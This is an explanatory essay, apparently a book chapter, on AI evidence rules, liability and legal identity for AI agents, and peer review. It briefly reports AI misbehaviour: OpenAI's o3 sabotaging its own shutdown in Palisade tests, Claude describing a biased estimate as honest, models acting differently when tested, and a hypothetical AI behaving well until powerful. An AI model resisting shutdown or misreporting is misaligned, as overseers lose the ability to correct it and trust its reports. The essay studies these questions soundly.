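Using two copies of one model helps if one of them lies, because the other has the same information and a reason to reveal it. It does not help if both believe the same falsehood. Pradhan and Goley's experiment tested the models on a kind of flaw that most of them missed even when they reviewed the claim alone. The flaw involved a permutation test, which compares a result with random reshufflings of the data. With 999 reshufflings, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, so a smaller one must be wrong. The six models named this kind of flaw in only 0–23% of cases.

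In a debate between two such models, an opponent would probably expose an impossibly narrow confidence interval but miss an impossible p-value. The prospect of winning gives a debater a reason to search for errors, but doesn't help it find those it can't recognise. A judge who took the opponent's silence as a sign that the claim was sound would become more confident in the error. A debater built on a different model might catch it, but all six models in this test, from four families, did badly. A short program that checks the arithmetic would be more useful for flaws like this one than another debater.

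### Proposed Rule 707

American courts have so far dealt with AI testimony mainly through rules written for people and older machines. If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The rules leave a gap when AI output is presented without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule squarely prevents.

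The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out a revised draft in May 2026. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the draft would apply to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. The party offering the output would have to show that it:

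- helps the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The party offering an AI system's output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

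The committee's draft notes list what a judge should ask about the system, including what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether people independent of the developer have tested it. The tests should resemble the case at hand. For example, a facial-recognition system that works well on passport photographs may fail on dark security footage.

The draft is not in force, and it may never be. The original version was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and many commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence but decided in May not to advance the rule yet. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated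 in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a symposium for October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

In a proposal summarised by Legal Theory Blog, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The officer could then repeat what ChatGPT wrote only if the statement fell under an exception to the hearsay rule. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises the related question of how a party could test AI evidence at trial once a judge had admitted it without an expert.

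### Questioning a witness that can be copied

The committee's objection is strong for a program that only outputs a matching score. But a language model can answer follow-up questions, and lawyers could question it in ways that are impossible with people. For example, they could ask a fresh copy of the model the same question again, and it would have no memory of the earlier answer unless somebody supplied it. A human witness would remember being asked before and try to be consistent.

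Suppose a model advises a court on a company's value, and the other side suspects that it favours the firm that built it. The lawyers could put the question to 200 fresh copies with the real company name, and to another 200 with the name of a rival but all the financial facts unchanged. If individual valuations vary with a standard deviation of £10 million, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

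$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}}=£1\text{ million}.$$

A bias of £3 million would then be clearly visible. With one answer to each version, the standard error would be about £14 million, which is too large to detect that bias.

The same method can expose guesswork. If 200 copies give widely different dates for a meeting, the model probably doesn't know the date. But agreement among copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among separate witnesses, because the copies may share a false belief from training or have read the same false document. Repeated questioning is therefore better at revealing bias and inconsistency than shared errors, which only outside evidence can expose.

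The lawyers also have to question the same version of the model, with the instructions, memory and documents it had at the time, and the operator may have changed or deleted any of these. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The draft notes to Rule 707 are therefore right to include questions about records, reproducibility and access for the other side.

Records of what a model read, which tools it used and what it wrote can be more complete than any person's memory. The model's written reasoning is a weaker record. In its reasoning about the giraffes, for example, Claude described a biased estimate as honest. Records can also be forged. Furman's committee has drafted a separate rule for material that may be an AI fabrication. A party who challenged an item would first have to present evidence that it was fake, and the other side would then have to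 show that it was more likely than not authentic.

An oath adds little to the reasons for trusting an AI witness. Training may give a model something like the human dislike of lying, which could be one reason the advisers in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment revealed so much. But a model can promise to be honest and still give a slanted answer, so the promise is weak evidence. The threat of a perjury penalty adds even less, because a court can't fine or imprison a copy that stopped running when the conversation ended. Any penalty would have to fall on a person or company behind the model.

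## Who answers for an agent's acts

Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives people a reason to take care, but only if the defendant has assets to lose. An AI agent legally owns no property, so a court has to look for a person or company behind it. That search can be very long when agents hire one another.

### When agents hire agents

Suppose a shop uses a purchasing agent built by company X. The agent hires company Y's agent to find a supplier, and Y's agent asks company Z's agent for the supplier's bank details. Z's agent returns an old account number with a warning that nobody has confirmed it. Y's agent passes on the number without the warning, X's agent pays, and the shop loses £90,000 to whoever now controls the account. No human chose Y or Z, and the shop's owner may never have heard of either.

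Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, explained why existing legal doctrines are hard to apply to such chains. Product law's rules for component makers rest on the assumption that somebody picked the parts in advance, but here an agent picked them while it was working. An employer is liable for acts it authorised, but nobody at the shop or at X authorised anything Z's agent did. A court can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed, and most systems keep no record of what one agent passes to another.

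Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that another developer, modifier or user was at fault.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the problem of finding the human or company behind an agent's action. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. The problem is hard partly because people will hide. In one version of their home-network story, a single user secretly tries to build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, by using cheap open-source agents to lure an innocent copy of Claude into the intrusion. An investigator who followed Claude's trail would arrive at the wrong household. Even careful users may prefer untraceable agents, because any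 agent might make its user liable.

Arbel and colleagues think that tracing an agent's acts to a human won't be enough. The human may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even one who is solvent and within reach often can't predict or watch everything an agent does. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law may hold Walmart liable if it hired carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to act directly on AI agents too, by taking away resources the agents need for their goals. This can work even if agents don't feel or fear anything, as long as they change any plan that would lose them resources.

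Punishing the wrong agent deters nobody. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she can do as she likes. If the twins share aims and don't mind which of them achieves them, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Thick identity means drawing these boundaries for AI, so that each unit the law deals with has stable goals of its own.

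It's hard to know where one AI agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when it was asked to allow the machine, rather than itself, to shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when they were also told that no other copy existed and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern to their copies, so a group of copies might count as one agent. The evidence is weak, since the added words also make the shutdown sound more drastic. But if a change of wording can change where the boundary lies, a court could hardly establish it by examining the model.

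### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues' solution is a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI agents, which they call an algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It would work like this:

1. A human sets up the company and discloses who owns it. Later changes of ownership take effect only once they are on the public record.
2. The company holds money and other property in its own name. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
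3. An AI manager receives a private key, a secret number that lets it sign for the company. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key in a national register.
4. The manager issues narrower permissions to other agents. One may look at network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100.
5. Before a deal, the other side checks the signature and the limits. A purchase above the limit fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's credit limit.
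6. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the company and its owners.

The owners would normally lose no more than they had put into the company. Courts could still hold them personally liable if they underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not use this defence, because the law would not recognise any separate agent inside it. Any agent with a valid permission could therefore cost the company its assets, which gives the manager a strong reason to be careful about which agents it lets in. The claim about thick identity depends on this incentive.

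An agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and computing power costs money. Suppose one copy of Claude manages a company and has instructions to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another copy, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks to join. If the manager gave the newcomer full powers, the newcomer might spend the company's money on a ticket to Copenhagen. The manager could instead let it only compare taxis to the airport, and give it more powers later if their goals prove compatible. Companies whose managers choose badly will waste their money on conflicting projects, run out of computing power and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to work out how many AI systems each company contains.

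### Would scarce computing power be enough?

Arbel and colleagues base this prediction on economic reasoning and did not test it in an experiment. Their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, supports the assumption that agents react to incentives, but not the further claim that AI managers will recognise and keep out agents with other goals. The models that Robinson and colleagues tested often followed advice that they themselves rated as harmful, so they might not make good gatekeepers. Companies with bad gatekeepers would eventually fail, but they would harm people first.

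The argument also holds only if managers have lasting goals. An agent whose only task is to book one flight has no use for the company's money next week, so it has as little to lose as a seller about to leave the market. A manager that runs a warehouse for years fits the theory much better.

Even a manager with lasting goals can lose only what the company owns. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of damage, and a safeguard that costs £2,000 a year would halve that chance. A company that has to pay for all the damage would avoid £5,000 a year in expected losses by buying the safeguard, but a company with assets of £100,000 would avoid only £500, so it is better off not buying it. Courts could hold the owners liable if they had put in too little capital, but a required minimum, which works like a stake, would settle in advance how much they must put in. Goals can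 also be coherent without being lawful, since a well-run fraud can keep its agents working together and its computing bills paid.

Another gap is that some acts need no signature. The agents in the home-network story got into other people's networks by entering default passwords, which doesn't require a company certificate. Investigators might still find the A-corp through whoever sold it computing power. But a small open model can run on its owner's computer, and a botnet runs on computers that belong to other people, so there may be no seller.

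Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to check its credentials, some agents will lie about theirs, and some customers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to register, to punish false credentials, and to make businesses check the credentials of agents they deal with. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

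A harder case is an AI system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Giving it a company would help it gather resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that those held in an A-corp are visible to legal authorities, who can confiscate them. They add that a legal way to prosper makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to defend the legal order. These replies are fairly convincing for an agent that stays dependent on its bank account, but weaker for one that waits until it no longer needs the account. Relying on other companies as a check also assumes that their managers differ. If most of them run on the same two or three models, they may share the same flaw. Arbel and colleagues mention mandatory variety in training as a possible safeguard.

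One worry is that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, possibly to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or let a company grow only as its record improved. All this depends on governments staying strong enough to tax and regulate very rich companies, and people who fear a gradual loss of human control doubt that they will. Another problem is that the AI manager has less reason to protect the company's money if the human owners can withdraw it whenever they like. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let a successful manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. That would strengthen the incentive, but it would also give more money to AI systems whose goals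 their owners may not share.

### Binding only people and firms

Many legal scholars would not hold AI agents themselves responsible for their acts. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties "among *human beings*" when robots and AI cause benefits or injuries. Arbel and colleagues also cite later work by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argue that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy agents, and by Lynn LoPucki, who argues for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

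The case for this view starts from the fact that an agent's developer and operator have more control over its conduct than any employer has over a person's. They can retrain, reconfigure or withdraw the agent, whereas Walmart can't rewrite its employees. Arbel and colleagues answer that liability deters nobody when preventing the harm was impracticable. But an operator that can't foresee what an agent will do can still give it less authority, buy insurance or not use it for that job. If operators had to pay for the harm whether or not they were careless, they would have a reason to consider all these options.

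A victim also doesn't always need to know which agent was at fault. Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers consider joint liability, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Under the presumption, the shop could claim its £90,000 from X, and X could then try to recover part of it from Y and Z. X would have good reason to keep records and avoid agents whose makers couldn't pay their share.

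This approach fails when the responsible person is anonymous or out of reach, and the A-corp would also fail if that person never registered one. When an operator is within reach but has little money, compulsory insurance or a deposit could compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person or capping what the owners owe. The most useful parts of the proposal are probably the public register, the signed permissions and the assets set aside for victims. A legislature could adopt all three even if it doubted that A-corps would develop coherent goals.

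### Duties without personhood

Making humans pay for an agent's acts doesn't establish what the agent did wrong. Employers answer for an employee's wrongful acts, but an act is wrongful only if it breaches a duty, and AI agents have no legal duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since the law gives duties to neither. The paper argues that agents should refuse illegal instructions from the people they work for. That also requires a way to tell which of an agent's actions would be illegal.

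One solution, which O'Keefe calls the fictive approach, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This approach needs no new legal category. People can similarly call the acts of a king who is immune from prosecution lawful or unlawful by imagining that he had no immunity. O'Keefe prefers to make agents "legal actors", which would have real legal duties but need not have any rights. They could not own property or sue unless lawmakers later chose to let them.

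His main reason is that the comparison with humans will become strained. An agent might read dozens of books in a day, erase its own memory, or hand a task to copies whose reasoning it can predict almost perfectly. Judges and jurors would have to decide whether a human would have broken the law by doing things no human can do. The fictive approach also can't handle a law written only for AI, such as a ban on erasing memory during an investigation, because no human could break it.

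Giving AI agents real legal duties would make it simpler to hold employers liable for their agents' acts, though O'Keefe concedes that courts could also do this under the fictive approach, which treats agents as if they had duties. His proposal defines what counts as a wrong, but not who can be sued or who pays. If an agent has no assets, its victim is compensated only if somebody else has to pay. The proposal also leaves open which copies of an agent count as the same legal actor, and O'Keefe expects the law to need new doctrines for that.

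### What signatures, permissions and attestation prove

Thin identity depends on evidence that links an action to an owner. The simplest kind is a signed identifier, like the one an A-corp's manager uses. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who that person or agent is, because a thief may have stolen the key or many copies of an agent may share it. A register can link the key to a company, but the link is only as reliable as the registrar's check of the company's owners. The register need not show the owners' names to every customer. Similarly, a shop that accepts a payment card usually relies on the bank to know who the cardholder is, and investigators can get the name from the bank through the courts.

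Delegation records show where an agent got its authority. The shop might sign a permission for X's agent to spend up to £100,000 before Friday, and X's agent might sign one for Y's agent to search for suppliers but not pay them. At each step, software can check that nobody has passed on more authority than they had. But in the example, X's agent was allowed to pay and paid less than its limit, so every permission could have been in order. The permissions would show that the payment was authorised, but not whether it was sensible or whether the agent had been tricked.

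The court also needs the messages to find out what went wrong. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The log would show that Z's agent sent a warning and Y's left it out. Z could alter its own log afterwards, but if each agent signs what it sends and the recipient keeps the signed message, the altered log wouldn't match the recipient's copy. Even with a perfect log, the court would still have to judge whether X's agent should have confirmed the account number before paying £90,000.

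Signatures and logs do not show which software was using the key. Some processors can show this through remote attestation. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, including the model and its instructions, and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. Changing one word of the instructions changes the fingerprint. A client can compare the fingerprint with that of a version tested by an independent laboratory. Attaching a record to a fixed version of an agent requires this kind of proof. A lawyer who wants to question the version that gave the advice also needs it.

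The proof covers only what the processor measured. An agent that looks up its memory on another server, or calls another company's model, may pass the check even though that memory or model has changed. An operator that rents its model over the internet can't attest to it without the provider's help, because the model runs on the provider's machines. The client also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware. A matching fingerprint shows that the tested software ran, but the software may still behave worse on a new task than it did in the tests, and the fingerprint doesn't establish who will pay if that happens.

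### Standards and laws in 2026

Official work on agent identity has only recently begun. According to Srinivasan, the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity as a core research priority. Its concept paper describes how existing identity management methods could be adapted to systems of many agents. In January 2026, Singapore published the first government framework specifically for governing AI agents.

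Industry already has some of the necessary tools. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol define how agents communicate with tools and with each other across company boundaries, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for logging what agents do. A group at the web standards body W3C is working on open standards for identifying and finding agents. In June, Srinivasan found that the missing piece was a legal requirement to use such tools. The EU's AI Act divides duties between an AI system's providers and its deployers, but it may be that neither knows which other agents the system called on while running.

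Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that members govern through software on a blockchain. In May 2026, Javier Milei's government in Argentina sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. The bill would make such a company answer with its assets for harm its agents cause, and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. Arbel and his coauthors criticised the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It made no provision for digital keys and had no rules on disclosing the owners, so a victim might be unable to show which company's agents had caused the harm.

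Even the bill's most autonomous type of company needed a human representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). That would be little help to someone the company harmed three years later. In August the government said it would go further and require a responsible person for every automated company, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported. This person could be a human or another company, so a victim might still have to trace several layers of ownership to find a human.

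The promised change did not end the criticism. The measure was still a bill in late September, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) feared it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

### What a copy inherits

Even a register naming every agent's owner would leave open what happens when an agent copies itself. Suppose a delivery-planning agent promises a customer a month of routes and then copies itself. The copy can plan routes just as well, but the law still has to decide whether it owes the customer anything and who gets paid for its work. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, describe three possible rules. The law could treat the copy as a new, independent supplier; as extra capacity that the original provider licenses out, with a temporary worker carrying out each task;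 or as a successor that takes on the original's commitments but not the money in its account.

They ran all three rules in a simulation with 16 providers, one copy of each, and eight customers. The customers posted 64 prepaid route-planning tasks, which competed for four computing slots.

| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
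| Who owes the work | The copy | A temporary worker with no account | The original and its copies jointly |
| Who gets paid | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the work |
| Economic participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary workers | 40 |

The planning was identical under all three rules, including the routes and completion times. The simulation therefore shows that one technical act is compatible with three different sets of rights and duties, and that software can carry out each set consistently. Gurney and Morstatter state that it shows nothing about efficiency, incentives or realism. Every task succeeded, so the simulation included no case in which someone had to answer for a failure.

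The rules would differ most in that case. If copies are new suppliers, an operator could give risky jobs to fresh copies and keep the original's money out of customers' reach. Under the licensing rule, the temporary worker owes the work but has no account, and the provider collects the payment, so a customer could recover nothing unless the law also made the provider liable. Joint responsibility would give the customer more parties to pursue, but someone would have to decide how much each owed, and whether a copy made last week should be liable for a promise made last year.

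An A-corp avoids some of these problems by keeping the copies inside one company, where the same assets back all their work. The problems return when a copy leaves with some of the money to run its own company. The first company's customers and lenders will then want to know whether they also have claims against the new one.

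## How peer review tests claims

Peer review is meant to catch false claims before a journal or conference publishes them, whereas liability determines who pays after somebody has relied on one. Peer review lets readers use work from fields they don't know, by authors they have never heard of.

### From submission to decision

The steps vary between fields, but NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is a well-documented example. In 2021 its four program chairs, who act as editors, handled 9,122 submissions with the help of more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how it worked:

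1. Authors submitted a paper without their names on it.
2. An area chair, who oversaw a batch of papers, recommended reviewers. Almost every paper had at least three, who each wrote a report and gave a score from 1 to 10.
3. The authors had a week to answer the reports.
4. The reviewers discussed the paper and the answers, and could change their scores.
5. The area chair recommended a decision and explained it to the authors. More senior chairs compared recommendations across areas and discussed borderline cases.

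After publication, other researchers may try to replicate the result, which means testing the same claim with new data.

Reviewers write their reports before discussing the paper, which keeps them from echoing each other's first opinions the way Coleman's Columbia professors did. The authors then answer the reviews, which clears up misunderstandings and exposes claims they can't defend. An area chair can side with one reviewer who found a broken proof against two who liked the paper, even though a majority vote would favor the paper.

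Only replication tests a claim against new evidence. Before a claim is replicated, reviewers mostly rely on what the authors wrote, and they may not check all of it. On the 2021 review form, reviewers could call themselves fairly confident while stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics.

### Why criticism has to be answered

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that data never support a theory on their own. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such behaviour and are not a by-product of it. Researchers often don't notice they are making such an assumption. Someone who doesn't share it can point it out, so for Longino a claim is justified partly by surviving criticism from several points of view.

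Criticism does this only under certain conditions. Longino lists four:

- There are recognised places for criticism.
- The community takes up criticism, which she defines as "response and change".
- Critics can appeal to public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Intellectual authority is roughly equal. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that anyone's view counts at first, but people can lose equal standing by not responding to criticism.

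Peer review provides a place for criticism but is less good at making sure that criticism leads to change. Authors can ignore a damning report and send the same paper elsewhere, much as a seller with bad ratings can start afresh. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues. Many of them were probably sound or much improved, but NeurIPS keeps its reviews of rejected papers private by default, so the next reviewers may never learn about a flaw that the last ones found.

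Criticism after publication can also have little effect. The Stanford entry cites research showing that scientists rarely try to replicate studies and that contradicted results persist in the literature. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before it was debunked.

Longino also warns that a community will not criticize an assumption that all its members share. Members may even become more confident in it, because it seems to have survived a demanding test. Adding reviewers from the same community would not help, just as adding copies of one model did not help the prediction market in Begin and colleagues' experiment.

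### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 and 2021 the chairs chose about a tenth of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. In 2021 the committees did not know about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
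| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

If two committees each accept a share *a* of papers at random, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, which gives the figures for random decisions. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but a new committee would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Rejections were more stable, partly because they were more common. In 2021, one committee accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

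Committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

Most of these disagreements were not about whether a paper was correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers that had split the two committees. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs considered four papers that one committee had accepted to be fatally flawed, and the conference rejected them.

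The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors defended only the copy with the better scores. It may also understate it, because authors withdrew 118 of the 580 papers after seeing both sets of reviews, and one of the committees might have accepted some of these. *The Review Lottery (2026)* simulated pairs of committees using reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its disagreement rate for 2021 matched the one at NeurIPS.

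The chairs who ran the 2014 experiment later examined where the inconsistency came from. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, split each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of paper *i*'s score on which reviewers agree, *b*ⱼ is how harsh or generous reviewer *j* generally is, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s personal opinion of paper *i*. After correcting for harshness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores came from individual opinion.

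In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. The real figure in 2014 was about half, and the small sample could explain the difference. But the figure was also about half in the much larger 2021 experiment, so personal opinion is probably not the only source of inconsistency.

Agreement between the committees would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. They add that some variation can be useful because it prevents every committee from rejecting the same unusual kind of paper.

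One study compared reviewers' scores with later citations, an imperfect measure of a paper's influence. Among the 414 accepted papers, those with higher scores did not tend to receive more citations, but among rejected papers they did. This suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### Hiding the author's name

An author's name gives a reviewer information about past work, but it may also make the reviewer less critical. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two at a conference on web search. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which saw the authors' names, and assigned each of 500 papers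 to two reviewers from each group.

Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by the amounts in the table. The last column shows how this would change a 30% chance of a positive review.

| Author | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1.63 | 41% |
| From one of the top 50 universities | 1.58 | 40% |
| From Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |

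Papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of other papers. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but it was when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with earlier studies. Two of the study's three authors worked at Google, so their recommendation that the conference consider hiding authors' names went against their employer's interest.

The analysis controlled for the double-blind reviewers' ratings of each paper, but ratings from two reviewers are only a rough measure of quality. Reviewers who saw a well-known name may therefore have learned something true about the paper from it. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, so the same paper may have attracted different kinds of reviewers in each group. The experiment ended before the discussion and final decisions, so it can't show how many extra papers by famous authors were accepted.

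Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors at obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Bias towards prestige may explain the rejections, but a selective journal with inconsistent reviewers might have rejected most of these papers under their real authors' names too.

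Blinding is also imperfect. In one study, software identified who wrote 40–50% of anonymous papers, and about 80% when the authors had published at least 100 others. Still, reviewers can judge a proof without knowing who wrote it, so peer review depends less on authors having a lasting identity than a reputation system does.

### What replication finds

Reviewers can't see the studies that authors left out. Suppose researchers test 200 ideas, 40 of which are true. Their studies detect 80% of the true effects, and wrongly find an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none. They get 32 correct positive results and 8 false ones. If they submit papers on only these positive results, one paper in five is wrong, and even a perfect reviewer may find no fault in the wrong ones.

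In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues report attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

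A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false, because the new study may differ in some way that matters or miss a real effect by chance. Success rates also ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures, although the highest figure came from a method that counted the original evidence again. But small samples are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

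Reviewers would have found some problems more easily if they had had the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in the same programme. Researchers who repeated the original analysis got at least approximately the same answer for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, but for 38% of papers whose datasets they had to rebuild from public sources. Many journals have since begun to require authors to share data and code.

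The programme also asked people to predict which findings would replicate. Participants in a prediction market were right 78% of the time, and groups that discussed each claim were right 76%. Since about half of the findings replicated, guessing would have been right about half the time. People could therefore often spot a doubtful claim that had passed peer review.

### Reviewers with something to gain

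A reviewer may be the author's friend or work on a rival theory. The editor can give that reviewer's report less weight, as a court might with a witness who has a stake in the case, but only if the editor knows about the conflict of interest. Authors can do little to expose the conflict, because they usually don't know who the reviewer is and can't cross-examine them.

Conferences try to exclude reviewers with a conflict of interest. At the web-search conference, software compared the email domains of authors and reviewers, and reviewers could declare other conflicts. Hiding the authors' names might make conflicts harder to detect, since reviewers can't declare a link to an author they don't recognise. Conflicts were on record for 59 of the 121 reviewers who saw the names and 47 of the 121 who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

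An email check cannot reveal a secret agreement between two researchers to praise each other's papers. They must first be assigned those papers, which is easier when reviewers can bid on the papers they want. One conference had 242 reviewers and assigned four to each paper, so random assignment would give an author's friend less than a 2% chance of reviewing the author's paper. But a typical paper received about 11 bids. If the conference chose at random among the bidders, a friend who bid would have more than a one-in-three chance. Hiding authors' names would not prevent this, because the author can tell the friend the paper's title.

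One dishonest report may be enough to get a paper accepted. On the NeurIPS scale, a score of 5 is just below the standard for acceptance and 6 is just above it. If two honest reviewers give a paper 5 and the author's friend gives it 9, the average rises to 6.3. An area chair who reads the reports may notice that the praise is empty, but one who relies on averages won't. Assigning reviewers at random makes deals between authors and reviewers harder to carry out, but it also means the reviewers know less about the subject. Detecting these deals requires records of who reviewed whom, so reviewers need a lasting identity even when authors don't.

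### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the truth

An employer can pay a weather forecaster according to whether the forecasts match the weather, but no similar outcome soon shows whether a paper was good. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a method called peer prediction, which pays reviewers according to how well their reports predict other reviewers' reports.

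Simply paying reviewers to agree does not ensure honest reviews. Adapting an example from Miller and colleagues, suppose half of all papers are good, and reviewers like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A reviewer who dislikes a paper should still think there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer liked it. A reviewer paid for agreement will therefore say "good" despite disliking the paper.

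Under peer prediction, the organiser turns each reviewer's report into a forecast of what the other reviewer will say. Here, a report of "bad" becomes a 54% forecast that the other will say "good", and a report of "good" becomes a 71% forecast. The reviewer who disliked the paper believes the 54% forecast, and will be paid based on it if they report honestly.

One suitable payment is a quadratic score, which is one minus the squared error of the forecast. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is

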